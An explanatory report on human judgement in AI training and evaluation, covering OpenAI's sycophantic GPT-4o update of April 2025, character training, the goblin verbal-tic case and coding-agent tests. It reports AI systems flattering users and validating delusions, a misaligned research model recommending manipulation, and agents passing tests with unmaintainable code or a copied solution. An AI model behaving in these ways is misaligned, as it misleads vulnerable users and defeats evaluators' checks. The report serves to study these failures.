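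Chung and colleagues also tried removing texts that were off topic or fitted none of the labels, and found no consistent benefit. This was a weaker test. One researcher labelled 360 texts per task, and a simple classifier trained on those labels selected the texts to remove. Four of the eight tasks had almost nothing to remove, and for clickbait headlines only five of the 360 texts were out of scope. The result therefore doesn't show that removing bad examples is useless.

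Removing suspicious preference pairs tends to work better than correcting them. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested 13 automatic cleaning methods on four datasets. Five methods came in two versions, one that dropped suspicious pairs and one that swapped the better and worse responses. In 16 of the 20 comparisons, the model trained after dropping pairs got the higher average score from a separate reward model. The best method overall dropped a pair when most of six reward models disagreed with its label.

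How often the correction is right can explain why these findings differ. Most film reviews are clearly positive or negative, and Chung and colleagues had a good classifier to decide which. Many suspicious preference pairs, however, are probably close calls. If 60 of 100 suspicious labels are wrong, swapping all 100 creates 40 new errors, whereas dropping them creates none.

People could label only the doubtful pairs instead. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model labels all the pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels then scores the same pairs. Where the two disagree very strongly, a program swaps the label. People label pairs from the next most doubtful group, the reward model is trained again, and the process repeats. On Anthropic's conversation data and the Reddit summaries, this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6 to 7 per cent of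 the human work. For 10,000 pairs at $1.30 each, human labels would cost between $780 and $910 instead of $13,000.

### Where a person's time is best spent

There is good evidence for correcting wrong labels in classification, although nobody in that study tested whether tired annotators do as well as the oracle. For fact verification and question answering, it's worth having people write a hundred or so examples when the rest of the training set is synthetic. For general helpfulness, a few hundred human choices on randomly selected data are hardly worth collecting. The same number of choices seem much more useful when they are made on doubtful pairs, and this also holds for summaries in terms of labelling accuracy.

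The value of editing is harder to judge. Professional writers' edits improved machine-written fiction, and edits to clinical summaries can help once someone has removed information the model couldn't have known. But none of these researchers gave one team a budget to edit synthetic text and another the same budget to choose, label or write, so there is still no good measurement of whether the extra information in an edit is worth the extra time.

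## Good scores and uneasy testers before the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version did well on OpenAI's metrics, and the users who tried it early liked it, but some of OpenAI's own testers felt something was wrong. The company released it anyway and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem dated 2 May, describes the reviews before the launch and how the company decided between its metrics and its testers' judgment.

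The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) gives a more serious example, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT's reply began "I'm proud of you".

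By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The version OpenAI restored was also somewhat sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose investigation for *The New York Times* drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that staff called the withdrawn version HH and the restored one, from late March, GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

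### The reviews before the launch

For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training separately, combines them into one model and then reviews the result.

| Review | What it covers | What it found in April |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of prompts for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good, including those on behaviour |
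| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model comes across to experienced staff who spend a lot of time with it | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether malicious users can get harmful help, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | HH was among the highest-scoring candidates |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage | Users seemed to like it |

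The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mainly covered deliberate misuse, which doesn't include cases where the model encourages a delusion that a user describes.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though sycophancy was against its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, wasn't yet part of the launch process. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, but early tests might have missed some of HH's behaviour. One described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how often a model repeats the answer a user prefers, which is different from praising a bad business idea. Still, OpenAI could have written a test based on the rule in its Model Spec without relying on anyone's intuition.

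### How users' ratings may have changed the model

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like a response. The April update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

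For example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 3 points higher than a flattering one, and two changes to the training each give the flattering answer 2 extra points. With either change alone, the candid answer still leads by 1 point, so a team testing the changes separately sees nothing wrong. With both, the flattering answer's total reward is 1 point higher, so training makes flattery more likely even though the primary signal still scores the candid answer higher.

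The public evidence for this explanation is thin. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. But Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer quoted by Georgetown Law, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A good test would be to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, but OpenAI's account includes no such comparison.

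### Why the A/B tests looked good

HH clearly won the A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. This is decent evidence that people enjoyed using HH, but weak evidence that it behaved as intended. Thumbs ratings were one of the A/B measures, and OpenAI had just started using the same kind of rating as a reward, so good ratings partly confirmed that the model had learned what the training rewarded. A check for over-optimisation would have needed separate evidence.

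In the worst cases, ratings can also favour the harmful response. A user who believes he is a divine messenger, and whose chatbot agrees, will probably give it a thumbs-up. Rare harm also barely changes an average, even when the people affected object. Suppose 560 of 1,000 users prefer the new version, including five whose delusions it has encouraged. If all five had voted against it, its win rate would have fallen only from 56 to 55.5 per cent.

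If the A/B tests compared HH with GG, the baseline was already too flattering, and a win over GG would not show how far either model was from what OpenAI wanted.

Most users may have still liked HH after the launch, since the complaints came from the most vocal ones. OpenAI withdrew it because it didn't behave as intended, and a popularity test doesn't measure whether a model does.

### What the testers noticed

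By OpenAI's account, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing. That could mean nobody asked the testers to look for it, or nobody reported it. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

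Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this account is right, the testers had identified the problem more specifically than OpenAI's phrase "slightly off" suggests.

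The two accounts can both be true if the discussion on Slack never became a formal finding in the launch review. Neither account is neutral, because the employees were speaking after a public failure, when it is easy to remember a clear warning, and OpenAI had a reason to make the warning sound vague. In both accounts, people whose job was to judge the model's behaviour had doubts before the launch, and the A/B results outweighed them.

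### Criteria that appear during grading

Testers may notice a real fault before they can name it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar from a study that asked nine people to write automatic checks for a language model's output. All nine had experience building products with such models and were recruited through a Twitter post.

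GPT-3.5 had extracted up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each one. Participants could spend up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool the team had built, and thought aloud as they worked. EvalGen suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each, either as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. The user marks some outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

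Only two participants chose to grade outputs before setting any criteria. One of them said grading had revealed rules that weren't in the prompt. A participant who had started with criteria thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they also changed what their existing criteria meant. Shankar and colleagues call both criteria drift. For example, one participant said "I think it's hard to know until you see it" about outputs that listed Nike when the tweet contained only the hashtag #Nike. This person hadn't considered whether the hashtag should count.

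Drift can also lower a standard. Two participants required everything the model extracted to be a proper noun. After seeing how often outputs broke this rule, both wanted to accept an output if most of its items were proper nouns. That may be sensible for tweets, but a tester who had spent a month with GG could get used to flattery in the same way. Trying to stay consistent doesn't solve the problem, because it can lead people to give grades they don't believe. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier grades.

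The study is small, and its participants had less than an hour with an unfamiliar tool, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how common it is. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to whatever the model produced, but they didn't test this. When asked whether the finished checks matched their own grades, participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

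*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) deals with changes between two rounds of rating. Participants rated ideas from an AI system in both rounds, along with a control idea, and the researchers tuned the system to the first round's ratings. To separate better ideas from more generous raters, they used a simple correction for each person:

corrected rating = second rating of AI ideas − change in rating of the control idea

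Suppose someone's average rating for the AI ideas rises from 6.0 to 6.6, while their rating of the control idea rises by 0.5. Subtracting that 0.5 gives a corrected rating of 6.1, so only 0.1 of the increase suggests better ideas. The researchers warn that an apparent improvement might vanish after this correction. OpenAI's testers could use the same method by including a few old responses, unlabelled, in every review.

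### How much weight a vague warning deserves

The testers' unease is well known only because the launch went badly. OpenAI's account doesn't include how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so nobody outside the company can judge how reliable the testers' warnings are.

Suppose 20 of every 100 updates have a serious fault and testers feel uneasy about all 20, though real testers would miss some. If they also feel uneasy about half of the 80 sound updates, they give 60 warnings, of which a third are right. If they feel uneasy about only a tenth of the sound updates, they give 28 warnings, of which about 71 per cent are right.

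In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, a contributor called Jessica accepts that experts may detect subtle changes better than benchmarks do. But she questions whether their judgements of a model's personality are stable, or very informative about the actual risk. Criteria drift makes her doubt about stability hard to dismiss. Experts can also share a taste that users don't, as the writers who edited machine-written fiction seem to have done.

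Even so, a warning that is right one time in three is worth a few days' delay before an update reaches hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for the worst replies they had seen, given HH and GG the same requests for personal advice, and counted the replies with unearned praise, so that others could check the testers' impressions. The episode supports investigating such impressions before a launch, but it gives little reason to let them decide whether the launch goes ahead.

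### What OpenAI promised

The post-mortem lists several changes. OpenAI said it would:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good
- give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing
- add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
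- let volunteers try some updates before release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI later started measuring sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying ones. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. If the same grader produced both the reward and the evaluation scores, GPT-5 may have improved partly by learning what that grader penalises.

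*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of the ChatGPT interface, found that GPT-5 pushed back more than GPT-4o and was less sycophantic, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added a test for emotional reliance.

OpenAI also seems to have become more open about updates. Its *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) covers new default models for ChatGPT and reports where they got worse. The document has no section on sycophancy but gives scores for emotional reliance.

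The promise to block launches is much harder to check. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of messages that complied with policy fell from 96.7 per cent for the previous default model to 90.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released Sol anyway, because online tests had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. This decision is easier to defend than the one in April 2025, because the simulations were deliberately difficult and the online tests measured the harm itself rather than user satisfaction. But in both cases OpenAI launched after a warning because the results from real users looked better.

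OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block even internal use of a model. OpenAI introduced these while tightening its controls on models with strong hacking abilities, so they address a different risk. They show that a model's behaviour can now delay its release, but they don't show that a tester's unease can do so. If a vibe check had ever stopped a launch, the public would probably not know unless OpenAI announced it.

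The commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

### How developers and researchers measure sycophancy now

Current tests define sycophancy in different ways, so their percentages aren't comparable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes SYCON Bench, which measures how quickly and how often a model changes its position under pressure, and ELEPHANT, which measures excessive validation of users' desired self-image. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares how many points a model makes for and against what a person is already inclined to do. All 102 models in its survey gave more supporting points than opposing ones, and there was no trend towards more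 sycophancy over time.

Anthropic ran an automatic classifier on real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The figure was 25 per cent for conversations about relationships and 38 per cent for those about spirituality. A tester who tried mostly other subjects could easily conclude that the problem was rare.

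Short tests can also miss sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models on 390 scenarios designed to bring it out, and 94 per cent of the failures it cites came after the model's first reply. It also included 110 scenarios in which some validation is appropriate, to catch models that are too cold. The researchers ran every scenario twice, once with an ordinary system prompt and once with one that told the model to put accuracy first.

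The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy but made all eight models fail more often when validation was appropriate. The increase was statistically significant for five of them.

| Model | Failures with the ordinary prompt | Failures with the accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.8% | 12.8% |
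| Grok 4.6 | 26.4% | 40.0% |

A developer who measured only sycophancy would call the accuracy prompt an improvement. OpenAI's emergency fix in April 2025 was also a new system prompt, and a change like that needs testing for coldness as well as flattery. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users found it colder and said they felt as if they had lost a friend.

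## Personality training for Claude and ChatGPT

A system prompt is the quickest way to change a model's tone, but developers can also train a personality into the model itself. Anthropic first did this with Claude 3 and calls it character training. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes a process in which Claude wrote all the training data:

1. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person. One begins "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear".
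2. Claude wrote messages that a user might send and that had some bearing on a trait, such as questions about values or about Claude itself.
3. Claude read the traits and wrote several responses to each message that fitted them.
4. Claude ranked its own responses by how well they fitted.
5. Anthropic trained a preference model (a reward model that learns from comparisons) on the rankings, and used it to train Claude.

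Suppose one of the messages is from a novelist asking whether her first chapter is ready to send to agents. One response tells her it's perfect, and two others point out that the second half drags. Given the trait above, Claude should rank the flattering response last. But if all three begin "What a wonderful thing to share", the ranking does nothing to discourage that opening. Claude might also favour a response that announces its commitment to honesty over one that is simply honest, because the first is closer to the trait's wording.

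A person reading the responses could notice both problems. Anthropic says that constructing and adjusting the traits was "a relatively hands-on process", with researchers closely checking how each trait changed the model's behaviour. The post gives no other detail about the checking, such as how many responses the researchers read for each trait or whether they ever dropped a trait because of what they saw.

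Choosing the traits also took judgement. Anthropic considered having Claude adopt each user's views, but rejected this as pandering. It also considered having Claude hold moderate views, which would still have trained it to accept a single view of the world, or claim to have no views, which would have made it seem more objective than it is. The researchers mostly chose broad traits instead, such as being willing to look at a question from several angles and still disagree.

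Anthropic has since said little more about the checking. Amanda Askell, the Anthropic philosopher who led much of this work, confirmed the outline of the process on a podcast and described it as being "without any human data", as quoted in Interconnects' *Character training*. In an interview for Vox's Future Perfect, *Claude has an 80-page "soul document"* (2026), she said she often evaluates models "holistically", looking for more nuance and understanding in their answers after training, and that she wanted "more and better science around this". Her comments suggest that expert impressions still carried a lot of weight a year and a half after the original post.

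The soul document is a long description of Claude's character that Askell mostly wrote. According to Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training*, Claude models began to describe it in late 2025, before Anthropic had announced it, and a researcher extracted long passages from a model. Anthropic then confirmed that it had trained models on the document. In this case, reading a model's output revealed what was in its training data. It can't reveal how well Anthropic checked the results, and Lambert points out that outsiders can't see how much effort a company puts into making its models follow such a document.

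### An open version of character training

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gave academic researchers the first public version of the method to study. Lambert and an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, are among the co-authors. The team trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to have each of 11 personalities. These included a sarcastic one, a loving one, a "flourishing" one that tells hard truths for the good of humanity, and a deliberately misaligned one that gives harmful advice while seeming helpful.

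For each personality, the team wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. They wrote five prompts for each statement and had Llama 3.3 70B write 45 similar ones, which made about 500 prompts per personality. They also used prompts from an existing general dataset.

In the first stage of training, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered the prompts in character with the constitution in its context, and the small model answered them without it. Each pair of answers became a preference pair for DPO, with GLM's answer marked as better. The training data left out the constitution, so the small model had to learn to behave in character without it. Because different models wrote the two answers, the pairs differed in more than character, and the small model may have picked up some of GLM's other habits.

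In the second stage, which the team calls introspection, the newly trained model answered ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. It also held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and the team fine-tuned it on all 12,000 transcripts. In one biography, the nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and that it had eight guiding principles, although its constitution has ten.

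### What the tests measured

Maiya and colleagues compared this training with two methods that take less compute: a system prompt containing the constitution, and activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity as it writes.

The researchers trained a small classifier to identify which of the 11 personalities had produced a response. Then they told each model to drop its character, with instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY", and checked whether the classifier could still identify the personality. Models given a personality only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. The fully trained models were the easiest to identify on average.

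In a related test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual style, and the trained model then had to answer "Tell me more". An LLM judge also compared the coherence of responses from the different methods.

| Result | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition after "Tell me more", first stage only (F1 score) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Recognition after "Tell me more", both stages (F1 score) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
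| Coherence win rate against a system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Coherence win rate against activation steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| Coherence win rate against the first stage only | 77% | 75% | 88% |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the classifier misses a personality or detects it where it's absent. These large improvements are good evidence that the second stage made the personalities more persistent. But persistence isn't always desirable. One of the instructions was "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style". A model that stayed sarcastic was scored as robust, even though it didn't follow a reasonable request from the user.

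A classifier also finds exaggerated personalities easier to recognise than subtle ones. A loving model that called everyone "dear" would probably score very well.

Another test measured which traits a model prefers. The researchers gave it two of about 150 traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without naming its choice. An LLM judge guessed the choice from the response, and the team converted 25,000 guesses into Elo ratings. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, so the training had made their preferences much more alike. But the judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the in-character training answers and judged coherence. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model judges may introduce "bias and circularity", and say that human raters would strengthen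 the findings.

The paper's claim that training had little effect on general ability looks too strong. The team tested three of the personalities on five benchmarks and reported that only the misaligned one caused notable changes. But Qwen's score fell on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model favours true answers over common misconceptions. It dropped from 54.7 per cent to 47.9 with the flourishing personality, which is supposed to be the candid one, and to 47.4 with the loving one. Both drops are about four times their standard error. Qwen's score on WinoGrande rose by more than ten points with both personalities, which surely doesn't reflect greater knowledge. These tests compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, so a change in its style may have caused both the drops and the gains.

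Standard benchmarks can also miss the harm caused by personality training. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models', and they agreed with false beliefs more often, especially when the user seemed sad. Their standard benchmark scores hardly changed.

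### Where Maiya and colleagues relied on reading

The team read a lot of output but report most of what they saw only in asides and appendices. They revised the constitutions after testing early models. They settled on ten turns for the model's conversations with itself because shorter ones lacked creativity and longer ones were often too esoteric to understand. They trained a separate classifier for each model after manual testing showed that the same trait came out differently in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They also tuned the strength of activation steering by hand, to 0.7, 4 and 525 for the three models. Lambert (2025) says in *Opening the black box of character training* that the team used "extensive vibe tests" alongside the classifiers.

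Some of what they noticed doesn't appear in any score. The flourishing model had started to soften its direct answers with phrases like "As someone who cares about your health and wellbeing". Such phrases fit the constitution's values and may have made the model easier for the classifier to recognise, but a user who saw them every day would probably find them tiresome.

Readers' judgments differed from the scores more clearly for the misaligned model. When asked how to assert control in a relationship, the model after the first stage talked about setting boundaries and slipped in advice to always get your way. After both stages, it openly recommended "strategic manipulation techniques". The researchers found the first-stage model's manipulation more subtle and in a sense more realistic, even though it broke character more often and the final models had better average scores for recognition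 and coherence. A developer who wanted a realistic test case for safety research might well prefer the lower-scoring version.

The people who made these observations knew which model they were reading, and the paper gives no counts. The observations are useful leads, but before relying on them, someone would need to count the disclaimers or have other people compare the two misaligned models blind. Lambert says a personality is easy to train into a model, but it is hard to make data that matches what you intended. Data meant to enforce a personality can easily go wrong "in an unexpected way".

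### How OpenAI came to count goblins

OpenAI had this problem with ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, one of several styles that users could choose. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how its models started filling their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures, and how long the company took to find the cause.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few outputs asked the team to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, although no benchmark score had fallen and no training metric had spiked.

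A rise of 175 per cent made the word 2.75 times as common as before. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, and it didn't find the new rate especially alarming. That was understandable, since a word that went from four responses in a million to eleven, for example, would still be very rare. But the count showed that something in the new model had changed, and nobody yet knew what it was.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time both users and staff noticed. OpenAI sorted the mentions by personality setting and found that most came from just one.

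| | Nerdy responses | All other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ChatGPT's responses | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Share of "goblin" mentions | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Share of mentions divided by share of responses | 26.7 | 0.342 |

The average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response elsewhere (26.7 divided by 0.342). For example, if a million responses contained 300 mentions, the 25,000 Nerdy responses would contain 200 of them, or one per 125 responses. The other 975,000 would contain 100, or one per 9,750.

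This showed where the habit occurred but not why. Nerdy's system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which can lead to odd metaphors even without special training. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI suspected training because the word seemed to become more common with each new model.

### The reward behind the habit

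To test this suspicion, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the scores of reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

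OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. The smallest number of datasets that can produce 76.2 per cent is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more of the 21 would favour the creatures only about 1 per cent of the time. So the pattern is unlikely to be chance, even if the audit covered only 21 datasets.

It is less clear that the reward favoured the words themselves. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this, much as Stiennon and colleagues did with their irrelevant question, by changing only "a little goblin in your code" to "a small bug in your code" and scoring both versions. OpenAI does not report such a test. This may not matter much for fixing the model, because a reward that makes goblins more common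 needs changing either way.

### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the mentions came from responses without that prompt. OpenAI also found that the creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion with the prompt as without it.

Two rates can rise by the same proportion and remain far apart. If the Nerdy rate doubles from 4 to 8 in 1,000 and the other rate doubles from 0.05 to 0.1 in 1,000, the Nerdy rate is still 80 times as high. But there were 39 times as many other responses, so even a very low rate produced plenty of goblins there. The model uses the same parameters for both kinds of response, and nothing in the reward kept training from changing the ordinary ones.

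Inspired by the goblin case, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test on small models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned each model on responses containing "Goblin", always with the same system prompt, then measured how often it used the word with that prompt and with others. How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. When the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56 per cent of responses with that prompt and 39 per cent with others. When the prompt described a playful mentor, which is much closer to Nerdy, the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt, where the rate was 62 percentage points higher than with other prompts.

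A second experiment may be more relevant to OpenAI. When the researchers first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, and then trained it again with a distinctive system prompt, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Once the habit was part of the model's ordinary behaviour, further training in one personality strengthened it everywhere. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on examples written to contain the word, whereas OpenAI's models learned from a reward, so the percentages don't apply to them. The results still suggest why it would be a bad idea to allow mentions of goblins in ordinary training data.

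### From outputs back to training data

OpenAI thinks a model's writing habits can spread through training data. In its account, reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs mention creatures, so the model writes about creatures more often. Developers then reuse its outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns the habit by imitation, even where the original reward never applied. DeepSeek's annotators may have spread phrases like "Okay, so" in a similar way.

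Even a weak preference can compound over several rounds of training. Suppose a developer keeps 60 per cent of outputs with a creature word and 50 per cent of those without. If the next model uses creature words as often as the selected outputs do, they become about 20 per cent more common in each round, as long as they are still rare. After five rounds they are about 2.5 times as common. A person who read the selected examples at any stage would see a few harmless jokes.

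When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". This is good evidence that the habit had reached the data, but it doesn't show how much of the later increase those examples caused. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without them.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4, and mentions of the creatures fell. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, retiring the personality would by itself have removed about two thirds of goblin mentions. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured the creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data.

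These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed the model not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that users found the instruction before OpenAI had explained it. The instruction could suppress the tendency but not remove it, and OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted the goblin references back.

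The investigation took about five months, starting with a complaint and moving on to counting the word, locating where it was concentrated, finding the cause and filtering the data. "Goblin" got onto the list only because of one person's odd experience. Filtering the data before finding the reward would have been a poor fix, because reinforcement learning would have kept putting the word back. The slowest part was between the count and the search for its source. OpenAI already had the 175 per cent figure in November, and splitting the mentions by personality setting then might have pointed to Nerdy months earlier, provided the habit was already concentrated there.

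The case also shows how much inspection can depend on luck. Goblins appeared in one response in several thousand, so most people who read a few hundred would never see one. The safety researcher happened to see several and mentioned them. Anyone could then search for the word "goblin", whereas the testers' unease before the sycophantic GPT-4o update came with no such search term.

### What a word filter misses

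A filter for "goblin" and "gremlin" would have left much of the problem in the data, because OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way. Most uses of "frog", however, were legitimate. If 900 of 1,000 training examples that mention frogs are about biology, cooking or children's stories, deleting all 1,000 removes nine good examples for every bad one and might make the model worse at answering questions about frogs.

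A word can be a verbal tic in one answer and appropriate in another. "Goblin" belongs in an answer about Tolkien, and "troll" belongs in one about online abuse. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the situation calls for, and they argue that frequency alone can't identify one. Interpreting a count requires a baseline, such as how often people use the word when writing for the same purpose, and someone has to read the uses in context.

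Editors could reasonably search for each suspect word, have people read perhaps 100 of the matches, and mark those where the creature is irrelevant. If nearly all the mentions of raccoons are gratuitous, a filter is enough. A person or an LLM judge needs to check each match for "frog" if most of them are about actual frogs. An editor could also change the metaphor and keep the rest of the example, which might be a good explanation of a software bug.

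Even a complete list of creatures would miss other examples of the same whimsical style. If the reward favours whimsy, the model can start mentioning wizards or haunted objects instead. OpenAI addressed this by removing the reward as well as the creature words, but examples written by a model trained with that reward could still contain forced jokes that mention no animals.

Many tics use only ordinary words. Wu and colleagues' categories include routine praise, stock openings and closings, formulaic contrasts, and reassurance that would fit any disclosure. The flourishing model's reminders that it cares about your wellbeing are another example. Because each phrase is ordinary and sometimes appropriate, the only way to find the pattern is to compare many responses and ask whether the phrase was useful in each.

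The overfamiliar tone that prompted OpenAI's investigation is this kind of fault. Users had complained about the tone, not about goblins, but OpenAI's account explains the goblins in detail and doesn't return to the complaint. The tone was harder to define than the word "goblin", which was easy to count and had a traceable cause. Removing every mention of creatures from the training data wouldn't necessarily have changed the tone.

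## Coding agents that pass the tests

Working code seems much easier to define than tone, because a program can run the code and check the result. A coding task for an AI agent usually comes from a real open-source project. The agent gets a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the project's files from before anyone addressed it. The agent edits the files, and the new code then passes or fails tests the agent hasn't seen. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such tasks, uses tests from the programmers who made the original changes.

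Developers use tests like these both to score finished models and as a reward signal in training, as NVIDIA did with code repositories. The tests suit both purposes because they run quickly, anyone can reuse them and nobody has to read the code. But they check only what the code does when it runs. In one task from *Research Update* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. Most of the 26 test cases give the function a word or a row of emoji and compare its output with the correct one. An undocumented function that nobody else could maintain could pass all 26, and so could one copied from the official solution. METR had to discard several runs because the agent had found that solution online.

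### Working code that maintainers would reject

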